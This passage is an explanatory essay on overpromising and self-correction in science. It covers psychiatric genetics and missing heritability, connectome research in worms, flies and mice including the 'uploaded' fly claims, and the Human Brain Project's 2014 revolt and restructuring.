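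In 2004 British researchers began planning a study to find out whether genome-wide scans were feasible. McDonald (2007), in *Common variants, common disease*, reports that a year before the results, some people still expected the project to "fall flat on its face". For each of seven diseases, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, made up of more than 50 research groups, compared about 2,000 patients with the same 3,000 controls. Half the controls were members of a national birth cohort and half were blood donors. Sharing them saved the cost of recruiting a new comparison group for each disease. Some controls probably had one of the diseases, but this weakened the comparison only slightly. The study tested roughly 500,000 variants per person and set its significance threshold at 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times looser than the one that later became standard.

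In 2007 the consortium reported 24 independent links, nine of them with Crohn's disease and seven with type 1 diabetes. About half confirmed earlier findings, and by the time of publication other teams had confirmed nearly all of the new ones they had tried to replicate. The scan also picked up 13 of 15 links that earlier researchers had replicated extensively, and it missed the other two for technical reasons. So the real findings in the older literature were mostly ones that had survived repeated tests.

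The study found only one link for bipolar disorder and none for high blood pressure. It had limited power to find weak effects, so geneticists had to pool data from many countries. Pooling helped most clearly in schizophrenia research. Around 2009, studies with a few thousand patients had found only a handful of relevant regions of the genome. In 2014, a consortium reported 108 regions, using data from nearly 37,000 patients. *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (Trubetskoy, Pardiñas and colleagues, 2022) reported 287, using up to 76,755 patients and 243,649 controls.

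Pooling required competitors to share data and analyse it the same way. In exchange, they got results none of them could have produced alone. Sharing also made old claims easier to check. Border's team could test direct effects in 443,264 people because a depression consortium had released its summary results.

Researchers also came to expect a new genetic link to be replicated in an independent sample before they accepted it. Risch said in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that genome-wide studies need careful validation too, though he thought they produced more reliable findings than candidate-gene studies had.

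Some journals changed their rules too. In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011) told contributors to *Behavior Genetics* that many of the past decade's published findings were probably wrong or misleading. From then on, a candidate-gene paper would usually have to be or include a well-powered replication, meet the genome-wide threshold in a well-powered study, or combine several studies of the same question. The journal would treat positive and negative replications equally, which made it less risky to spend years checking someone else's result. But the policy applied to only one journal, and the word "usually" left the editors some discretion.

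### Missing heritability

The stricter standards exposed a new problem. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. Family studies suggested a heritability of about 80% for height, but by 2009 the roughly 40 variants geneticists had found explained only about 5% of the variation. Geneticists called the gap missing heritability and proposed several explanations. The rest might lie in thousands of common variants with effects too weak to detect, in rare variants that the scans did not cover, or in interactions between genes. Or the family studies might have overestimated heritability, because relatives share environments as well as genes.

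*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the complete genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank to look for the missing share. It measured whether pairs of unrelated people who were slightly more alike genetically were also more alike in their traits, instead of adding up known variants. This shows how much of the variation genes explain in total, even if nobody knows which variants are responsible. The analysis included 40 million variants, many too rare for earlier scans.

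Across 34 traits and diseases, genome data accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rarer ones 20. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly. For some others, the genome estimate was still lower. Height, for example, had an estimated heritability of 71% from genomes and 88% from relatives. For the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, the genome estimate was only about a third of the family estimate.

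The result supports the view that much of the missing heritability was in variants too weak or too rare for the early studies to detect. But the 34 traits included no psychiatric diagnosis, so the result doesn't directly show whether this is true of depression or schizophrenia. The team also selected traits in which rare variants had a detectable effect, and warned that this might inflate the average contribution of those variants.

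The size of the gap also depends on which heritability estimate is used as the benchmark. The average heritability in the genome data was 28%, well below what many twin studies report. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* notes that two other methods also give about 30%, and argues that shared environments inflate estimates based on relatives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, people on both sides of the debate accept the new study but disagree about what it shows. The gap has therefore narrowed partly because geneticists can now measure more of the genome's influence, and perhaps partly because some of the heritability they were looking for never existed.

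Most of the individual variants also remain unknown. The common variants that the team identified explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare ones it identified explained 11% of that due to rare variants.

### What the new methods cannot do

The links that genome-wide studies find are mostly real but weak. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, the average common variant that passed the threshold explained 0.023% of the variation in a trait. By the calculation above, a study would need about 172,000 people to have an 80% chance of finding such a variant. A study of 847 people, even with the old threshold, would have had a 7% chance.

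Linking a region of the genome to a disease also doesn't show how the region affects it. A scan often picks up a group of neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together, and researchers have to work out which one matters and which gene it influences. Protein-coding DNA accounted for only about 17% of the heritability that Wainschtein's team measured, and it is harder to tell what the rest of the genome does. Trubetskoy and colleagues could name 120 genes likely to be involved in schizophrenia from the 287 regions linked to it. They found that the links clustered around genes active in nerve cells, which helps researchers decide where to look but is still far from a treatment.

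Doctors can combine many weak effects into a polygenic score. They count a person's copies of each variant, multiply each count by the variant's estimated effect, and add up the results. The 101-variant score for heart disease that predicted so little in 2010 was a crude early version. Modern scores can identify groups at unusually high risk, but they still predict poorly whether most individuals will fall ill.

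Polygenic scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. The variants in a score are often only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait, and these patterns differ between populations. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues estimated that scores built mainly from European data were about half as accurate in people of East Asian ancestry and less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry. Better statistics can help somewhat, but researchers mainly need to recruit more widely. Wainschtein's team studied only people of European ancestry because the UK Biobank contained fewer than 12,000 people from any other ancestry group.

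### Why the correction took so long

Seventeen years passed between Hirschhorn's review and Border's study. Researchers studying diabetes and Crohn's disease switched to genome-wide methods soon after 2007, but many in psychiatry and psychology continued with candidate genes, partly because the new method found little in psychiatry for years. Until the consortia were large enough, researchers who gave up on a favourite gene had few results to replace it.

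The hypothesis was also easy to adjust. When the serotonin gene failed to predict depression directly, researchers proposed that it mattered only under stress. When that result also proved unreliable, some proposed that the type or timing of the stress was crucial. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis, combined 22 studies and found the effect only under chronic stress. This effect may be real, and supporters also point to animal and human brain studies that fit the general idea. But each new way of dividing up old studies increases the chance of a false positive, so the claim needs a large new test with the analysis fixed in advance.

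Candidate-gene studies also remained easy to do and publish. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) gathered studies published between July 2012 and March 2019, after Hewitt had announced his policy. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still covers candidate-gene results, although it warns that any single common variant is unlikely to have a large, repeatable interaction with exercise.

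Much of the pressure for change came from specialists in statistics and behavioural genetics. Hewitt, Border and Keller all worked at the University of Colorado's Institute for Behavioral Genetics, and Hewitt edited one of the field's journals. They had the training to criticise the method, which many of the psychologists and clinicians who used its results lacked. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough.

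Public funders bore much of the cost. NIMH acknowledged in 2009 that researchers had invested considerable resources in studies that built on the 2003 finding, and that some had proposed selling the gene test to the public to predict depression. Medical Xpress' *Analysis does not support association between genetic marker, stress and risk* (2009) also quotes the concern of Risch's team about the use of unreplicated genetic findings in clinical, legal and social settings. Volunteers gave their time and DNA to studies that were too small to answer the question, and younger researchers spent years trying to extend false results. Researchers who had published the early positive papers mostly kept their publications and citations.

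## Connectomics: what a wiring diagram does and does not explain

Geneticists raised their standards of evidence and learned which regions of the genome to trust, though usually not what those regions do. Neuroscientists who map the brain have a similar problem. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The connectomes published so far are mostly accurate, but researchers overpromised on how much they would explain.

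### From the worm to "I am my connectome"

The first animal with a nearly complete wiring diagram was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The biologist Sydney Brenner wondered whether differences in wiring could explain why some mutant worms behaved strangely. His group in Cambridge cut worms into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from slice to slice by hand. John White, Brenner and two colleagues published the result in 1986. The paper ran to 340 pages, with the heading "The Mind of a Worm" printed along the top (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020, *The Mind of a Mouse*).

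The paper described only anatomy, and that description was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that much of the wiring of the ventral nerve cord was still missing, and that earlier attempts to complete the diagram had assumed without justification that a few neurons were typical of the rest. It also says that a finished diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

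Sebastian Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a bolder claim in a 2010 TED talk. He said "I am my connectome", meaning that a person's memories and personality may lie in the connections between their neurons. He called this a hypothesis, but nobody had any prospect of testing it on a person. Two years later he debated the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon at Columbia University. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Seung expected a full map to reveal how the brain computes. Movshon replied that you could know every connection and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

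Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder made the objection more precise in 2013. Bargmann studies the worm, and Marder studies a circuit of about 30 neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers had known the wiring of both for decades. They also knew that neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to one another, can make the same stomach circuit produce quite different rhythms. A fixed wiring diagram therefore contains several possible circuits, and you can't tell from the diagram which one is operating.

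### Testing the worm's wiring

Nobody has yet simulated the whole worm, which suggests that its wiring diagram is far from enough to do so. OpenWorm, a mostly volunteer project, set out in 2011 to build the entire animal in software, cell by cell. It has produced models of the body, the muscles and the nervous system, but not a complete simulation. This is weak evidence by itself, because OpenWorm has had little money, but better-supported groups have also kept to smaller targets. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates only a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards.

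Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided a much stronger test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which light could switch on a single neuron and active neurons glowed more brightly. In 113 immobilised worms, they switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They compared the responses with a connectome-based computer model that followed signals along every path, direct or indirect.

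The wiring did carry some information. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger actual ones. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost nothing. Across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The team then fitted the strength and sign (excitatory or inhibitory) of each known connection to the recordings, but the model still matched them poorly.

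Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to any neuron with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. Three types responded strongly although the model predicted no response. Their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way.

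The experiment has limits. The engineered worms were sluggish even before the researchers immobilised them, and wrong assumptions about timing in the model could explain some of the mismatch. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signals in larger brains, where they have further to drift. But some of the mismatch was visible in the recordings without any model, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a map of the worm's synapses is enough to explain its mind.

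### What the fly models assumed

Connectomics has had its best results in the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Two groups have used fly wiring to predict how living neurons behave. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the whole brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier partial maps to model the part of the visual system that detects motion. Neither group could simulate neural activity from the wiring alone, and they filled the gaps differently.

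| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | About 127,400 | 45,669, of 64 types |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Software's prediction of each neuron's chemical messenger | Gene-activity data on messengers and receptors |
| Strength of a connection | Number of synapses × one constant for the whole brain | Number of synapses × a constant for each pair of cell types |
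| Properties of single neurons | The same for every neuron; silent without input | The same within each cell type |
| Numbers to fit | 1 | 734 |
| Main omissions | Electrical synapses, neuropeptides, internal state, the shapes of neurons | Electrical synapses, neuromodulation |

Shiu's model is simple. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the input to each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. This input fades within a few thousandths of a second, while the receiving neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, that neuron fires too.

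The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Experiments on live flies confirmed the prediction.

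Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, but many of them were easy. In one experiment the team activated 106 types of neuron in live flies, and only 14 made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. It was wrong about some inhibitory neurons because the model's neurons are silent by default, so there was nothing to inhibit. It was also wrong about a neuron that probably uses neuropeptides, a failure that Bargmann and Marder might have expected.

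Lappalainen and colleagues had more unknowns, and estimated them using the circuit's function. They fed film clips to the model's light-sensing cells and adjusted its 734 unknown numbers until a second, smaller network could determine the motion in the clips from the model's activity. The training used no recordings from flies. They then compared the model's neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, their ten best models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responded more strongly to light or dark, and that the T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion.

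These predictions needed both the wiring and the training. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got light and dark right, but they predicted direction poorly. Trained models given only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect also did badly.

Even the two together did not determine how every cell responds. The team trained 50 models with identical wiring. In some, a cell called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, or to no direction in particular. The models that matched real flies were slightly better at detecting motion, but a recording from a live fly is a safer way to choose between the models. Jakob Macke, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information "could flow from A to B" but not which route it takes. AI researchers have much the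 same problem with artificial neural networks, even though they can read every connection.

Other neuroscientists doubt how far the fly results extend. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from cells in the fly's visual system and found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that the simulations give a sketch of what a region does, and compared them to a pointillist painting, which makes no sense if you stare at one dot. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) looks for small groups of neurons that may work independently, and concludes that researchers will have to stimulate neurons to learn how signals spread through the whole brain.

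The fly may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring determines much of their function, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has now come close. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. The team then worked around the clock for twelve days to cut the same piece of brain into almost 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes took about six months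 to photograph. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

The project's researchers recorded activity before mapping, which meant accepting part of the critics' case, that a map is much easier to interpret if you know what the neurons were doing. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the recordings and the map together to study which neurons connect. For each of 148 neurons whose outgoing branches had been checked by hand, they compared the cells it connected to with cells that came within five thousandths of a millimetre of it but formed no synapse. The connected cells responded more like the original neuron. This held within and between layers and areas of the visual cortex, and it depended more on what the cells responded to in a scene than on where in the scene it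 was.

Earlier studies had found this "like-to-like" pattern in smaller pieces of brain, so the result is probably real, though it comes from one mouse and only from excitatory neurons. The pattern is a statistical tendency and does not explain how the mouse sees. Ding's team found the same pattern in artificial networks trained on a simple task, and the networks performed worse after losing like-to-like connections than after losing random ones. The pattern is therefore plausibly useful to the mouse, but nobody has done the equivalent experiment in a mouse.

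Researchers can also infer structure from activity. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) used a model of the same mouse's recorded activity to predict structural features of its neurons.

### The map as a shared resource

As the maps grew, many of the researchers making them began to justify them differently. Abbott's team, which included Seung, wrote in 2020 that large projects in genomics and astronomy matter "not because they answer any single question" but because they let researchers keep asking new ones. On this view, a connectome is more like a telescope than a theory. The most important practical questions are then how much it costs per neuron, how many errors it contains, and whether other people use it.

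Most of the cost is now human labour. Software traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that correcting the female fly's brain took about 33 person-years, which is a little under half an hour per neuron. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports 166,700 neurons and 44 person-years (*果蝇版黑客帝国来了*, 2026), which is slightly over half an hour per neuron. The comparison is rough because the two maps cover different tissue, but it gives no sign that the labour per neuron is falling quickly.

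The team that built the female map has been fairly open about its errors. They checked 826 neurons a second time and found very little to change, giving the map a score of 99.2%, where 100% would mean no corrections. The synapses are less complete. Software detected about 130 million, but the map assigns fewer than half to a proofread neuron on both sides, mainly because people spent less time proofreading the thinnest twigs. The software also marks some synapses that do not exist, so the team advises users to consider ignoring the weakest connections, and its own analyses count only connections with at least five synapses. Users can correct mistakes, and the team plans to keep releasing new versions.

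The maps have been most successful as a resource for other researchers. By 2020, Abbott's team had counted more than 40 papers with new findings from fly wiring, and about half the cells in one large partial map had been unknown to science. Shiu's group built its model on a map that anyone could download. Seung told The Transmitter that having the connectome saves researchers from spending months or years on dead ends.

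Seung's own claims have also become easier to test. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that they help the fly recognise shapes. Other researchers can check this prediction by recording from those cells, but they could never test "I am my connectome" that way.

This was a real recalibration, because the field changed what it measured and what it shared freely, as well as its claims. But all three measures could improve for years without anyone understanding a brain better. Counting predictions that experiments confirm, as Shiu's team did, comes closer to the original goal.

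### The mouse and "promisomics"

Researchers also still made the old kind of promise. Abbott and colleagues deliberately echoed the worm paper in an article arguing for mapping a whole mouse brain. They estimated that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce about a million terabytes of data. They expected it to yield a complete list of the brain's cell types and a baseline for studying how experience changes connections. They also hoped for progress on autism and schizophrenia because, they wrote, faulty wiring "surely" causes at least some chronic brain disorders. They suggested that the mouse connectome could be a blueprint for AI systems that combine many abilities, which engineers had so far failed to build but have since built without it.

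The cost estimate assumes large technical advances. At the rate of the female fly map, correcting the reconstructions of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would take more than 16,000 person-years, and many mouse neurons are far larger than a fly's. A complete mouse connectome could therefore be made for hundreds of millions of dollars only if software took over nearly all of the checking. As of December 2026 nobody has published one. A project led by Harvard and Google, with US public funding, began in 2023 with the aim of mapping 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, in five years.

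Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, attacked the article as the latest in a line of big biological projects that overpromise and underdeliver. His main charge is that connectomics researchers map one level, the synapses, and then draw conclusions about others, such as behaviour and thought. Abbott's team had illustrated the scale of the task by comparing the worm's brain to the width of an airline seat and the mouse's to the distance from Boston to Lisbon. Gomez-Marin replied that you could photograph every inch of that journey without learning whether the traveller was going to a wedding or a funeral.

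He also thought the argument for the project was unfalsifiable. If making a connectome is the only way to find out whether we need one, no result could count against making it. Meanwhile, the money and talent the project uses are unavailable for other work. His point about falsifiability is a fair criticism of the 2020 article, which names no finding that would show the project had been a mistake.

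Gomez-Marin is less convincing when he says the worm's connectome taught us "virtually nothing" about its behaviour. Researchers have used it to work out circuits that link the worm's senses to its movements, and he admits that connectomes help explain simple motor patterns. The fly models appeared after his article, and they do connect levels, though only for simple behaviours such as feeding.

They also begin to answer his question about how much detail is too much. Lappalainen's team could merge the four T4 cell subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, without making the predictions worse. When they merged all the excitatory cells into one type and all the inhibitory cells into another, the predictions were no better than those of untrained models. Researchers can therefore find out by experiment which details matter. But none of this bears on autism, schizophrenia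 or the mind of a mouse, and his criticism of those promises stands.

### The "uploaded" fly

Early in 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu had become head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It released a video of a simulated fly body walking under the control of a simulated brain. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes the announcement's claim that Shiu's earlier model had predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". That matches the model's score on the 106 types of neuron, where always predicting a negative result would have scored 87%, but his team had reported 91% overall.

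The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the reply, which appeared about two weeks later. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a digital fly body. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach an extra artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly learned to walk, and since a worm has no legs, the walking must have come from the training.

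Eon had also used reinforcement learning to connect its fly's brain to its body. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model with Lappalainen, said that any random network might walk if connected to the body this way, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its fly was any better. The video lacked a baseline, the simplest alternative that a new method has to beat. Shiu's 2024 paper had included one, a version of the model with shuffled connections.

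Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He said that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. But he added that part of the company's aim had been to show that the idea was exciting and no longer science fiction. Brown and Michael saw the same thing among xenotransplantation researchers, who were more confident when raising money than in the laboratory. The correction at least came quickly, and from people who build such models themselves, whereas correction in psychiatric genetics took many years.

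It did not prevent the next round of overpromising. Within days of the male fly map's publication in September 2026, hobbyists were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one learning Doom and another that controlled Super Mario and kept walking into walls. A graduate student used GPT-6 Astra to put the fly into Minecraft two days after the map came out, and 新智元 concluded that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of individuals.

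Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and reached the opposite conclusion. In most of them, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior, or the training changed the connectome's own values. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault wrote that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem. He thinks the new map could help, because it includes the nerve cord that carries signals between the brain and the body.

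## The Human Brain Project: from simulating a brain to building shared tools

European officials backed a plan to simulate the human brain thirteen years before the "uploaded" fly, when nobody had a complete wiring diagram of any animal more complex than a worm. The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and did not produce the simulation. After a revolt by neuroscientists, it changed its management and aims, and it spent most of its ten years building a brain atlas, software and computing services for other researchers.

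### From a rat's cortex to a European flagship

Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years, was a respected experimenter. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, in 1994 he became the first person to record from two living neurons at once by attaching a fine pipette to each, which let him study how synapses strengthen and weaken. He grew frustrated that tens of thousands of neuroscience papers a year produced so little understanding, and his son's diagnosis of autism made the frustration personal. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), with a supercomputer from IBM. The project first aimed to simulate a single column of a rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. A column has about 100,000 neurons, and some neuroscientists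 regard it as a working unit.

In his 2009 talk, Markram raised the target to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. He suggested in talks and interviews that the model would speed up drug discovery, replace some animal experiments, help explain Alzheimer's disease, and lead to faster computers and cleverer robots.

That same year, officials at the European Commission who feared that Europe was falling behind in digital technology began planning a competition for "flagship" projects of at least €1 billion each. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". In January 2013 a jury of 25 experts chose two of the six finalists, Markram's project and one on the material graphene. Most of the jurors were not neuroscientists, and the Commission kept their names secret. Markram had not yet published a comprehensive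 peer-reviewed account of the rat column.

Markram and his colleagues were more careful in writing than in their talks. The grant proposal described shared computing infrastructure for brain research and aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". In 2011 Markram told the journal *Science* that he was really building a facility for making brain models, like a large telescope that scientists would book for half a day, and that the public would find it far more boring than they hoped. The later turn towards shared tools therefore departed more from the project's publicity than from its plan.

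### What the simulation needed and what it was for

A cell-level simulation calculates the voltage across each neuron's membrane over time. To build one, a modeller needs to know how many neurons of each type the tissue contains, where they are, how they branch, and which ion channels (pores that carry electric current) sit in their membranes. The modeller also needs to know which neurons connect, how strong each synapse is, how that strength changes with use, and what signals arrive from elsewhere. Shiu's team could later skip most of this for the fly because they had a measured wiring diagram and a narrow question about feeding.

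For the human brain, researchers had only fragments of this information. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) pointed out that the simulations had no detailed map of connections within and between brain areas to guide them. Laboratories had also collected their data under different conditions and had no common format for combining them. Both neuroscientists had joined the project despite doubting some of its promises.

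In October 2015 Markram and more than 80 colleagues published a digital reconstruction, built from incomplete data, of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a two-week-old rat. It contained roughly 31,000 neurons of 207 types. The team had no wiring map, so they placed digital copies of traced neurons in the volume, identified candidate synapses where the branches came close together, and removed candidates until the numbers matched averages from real tissue. About 37 million synapses remained. The model reproduced the results of several experiments without further adjustment. The team also found that changing the calcium level could switch the neurons from firing together to firing more independently.

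This was an achievement, because it suggested that modellers can fill some gaps in the data by inference. But the reconstruction had only one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. Most of the data came from slices of tissue in a dish, and the model did not learn or control any behaviour. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who reviewed the work, thought that much of its detail was probably irrelevant to some of the main predictions. They in effect asked for a baseline, suggesting that modellers add a biological mechanism only if a trained observer could tell the difference in some chosen set of measurements.

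The other objection was that the simulations had no biological hypotheses to test. Frégnac and Laurent considered this the most important problem, and more data would not have solved it. A team that built an accurate copy of a brain would have a second thing they did not understand, though one that is easier to experiment on. Mainstream neuroscientists compared the approach to copying a computer atom by atom in the hope of learning about its software. Supporters replied that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mainly technical obstacles, whereas nobody could say what a finished simulation of the brain would have to do.

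### The revolt of 2014

In spring 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee announced plans for the project's second phase that dropped the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought, memory and behaviour, and 18 laboratories with it. They also ended work on non-human primates. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that Markram said the dispute was over funding for the different parts of the project. Critics thought the cuts removed the researchers best able to judge whether a simulated brain did anything like what a real one does.

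On 7 July 2014, more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later. The signatories said the project was "not on course" and asked the Commission to closely examine its science and management before renewing it. If the Commission could not carry out a proper review, they wanted the money to go to ordinary grants for individual neuroscientists. More than 800 people eventually signed.

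The signatories also threatened a boycott, pledging not to apply for funding for "partnering projects". The Commission had agreed to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Most of the rest depended on scientists across Europe winning money for these projects from their own national agencies, and the Human Brain Project's managers would then have to accept the projects. A boycott could therefore deprive Markram's team of both money and the experimental data that their models needed.

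That autumn the project's board set up a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. In March 2015 his committee of 27 scientists, with two dissenting, agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and that several board members had benefited from their own funding decisions. Markram also belonged to every board that was supposed to advise him. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist on the committee, said he could not remember a project of this size being run so badly.

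The mediators criticised the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and said this had damaged its scientific credibility. A separate panel that reviewed the project for the Commission was milder about the management but told the leaders to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", as Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The mediators also wanted the project to break its simulation goal into smaller, better-defined computing problems that could model particular parts of the brain, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

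### What the project changed

The board had voted in February 2015 to dissolve the three-person executive committee, and a 22-member board took over. Markram lost his place in the leadership. The following table compares the mediators' main recommendations with the project's response, based on the project's reports and two other accounts. In *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, 2016), the project's leaders described the new arrangements. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), outside experts reviewed the whole decade for the Commission.

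| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Choose concrete long-term objectives that fit the time available | Made a European research infrastructure the primary objective, but kept "decoding the human brain" as the broader aim |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | Still had twelve subprojects in 2016; settled on three scientific areas for the last phase, from 2020 |
| Build complementary models at several scales, with platforms to run them | Opened six platforms in 2016, at first mostly separate, and later joined them together |
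| Restore cognitive and systems neuroscience | Chose four new projects in 2015, worth €8 million in total |
| Open part of the budget to outsiders | Held competitive calls for new partners |
| Make decisions open and accountable | Gave the final say to a board with one representative from each member country, and put science and management under separate bodies |

The financial controls also became stricter. The Commission released money in two-year instalments, each subject to a review of a new proposal. The project could also drop partners who had not contributed as expected. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply. This was close to a stage gate, but the reviewers judged each proposal as a whole, and the project had not set a specific scientific result in advance that it had to reach.

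Pipa and colleagues write that the project responded to the recommendations "in full". That is a fair description of the changes to governance, but it overstates the changes to the science. In September 2015 critics were still waiting for the revised goals, and Zachary Mainen, one of the letter's organisers, told Science|Business that the changes went in the right direction but might not go far enough. The project did not narrow its research to three areas until five years later. Even near the end, Pipa and colleagues found studies of smell, personality and kidney disease that they could not clearly connect to the project's goals. They described the work on brain-inspired AI as "quite fragmented" and concluded that the robotics researchers had never developed a strategy for their whole field.

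Outsiders and former members forced the correction. The Commission had approved the governance arrangements, and it began to discuss their problems only after the letter. Most insiders who could see the conflict of interest depended on the executive committee for their funding.

### Where the money came from

According to Scientific American, the project had received €607 million of its €1 billion by 2023, and only €406 million of that came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues count the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the lower figure fits the project's budget. The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders to expect €381 million from the Commission over the first four phases, and the EU later added €25 million for computing, which brings the total to €406 million. A planned fifth phase, worth another €100 million, never happened.

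The larger shortfall was in the other half of the budget, where national agencies and partner institutions were supposed to provide about €500 million but apparently provided about €200 million. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that the mediators had already found national agencies reluctant to take part. The scandal probably didn't help, but the design was risky anyway because the Commission had announced a sum that included money others had not agreed to spend.

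### What Europe got for it

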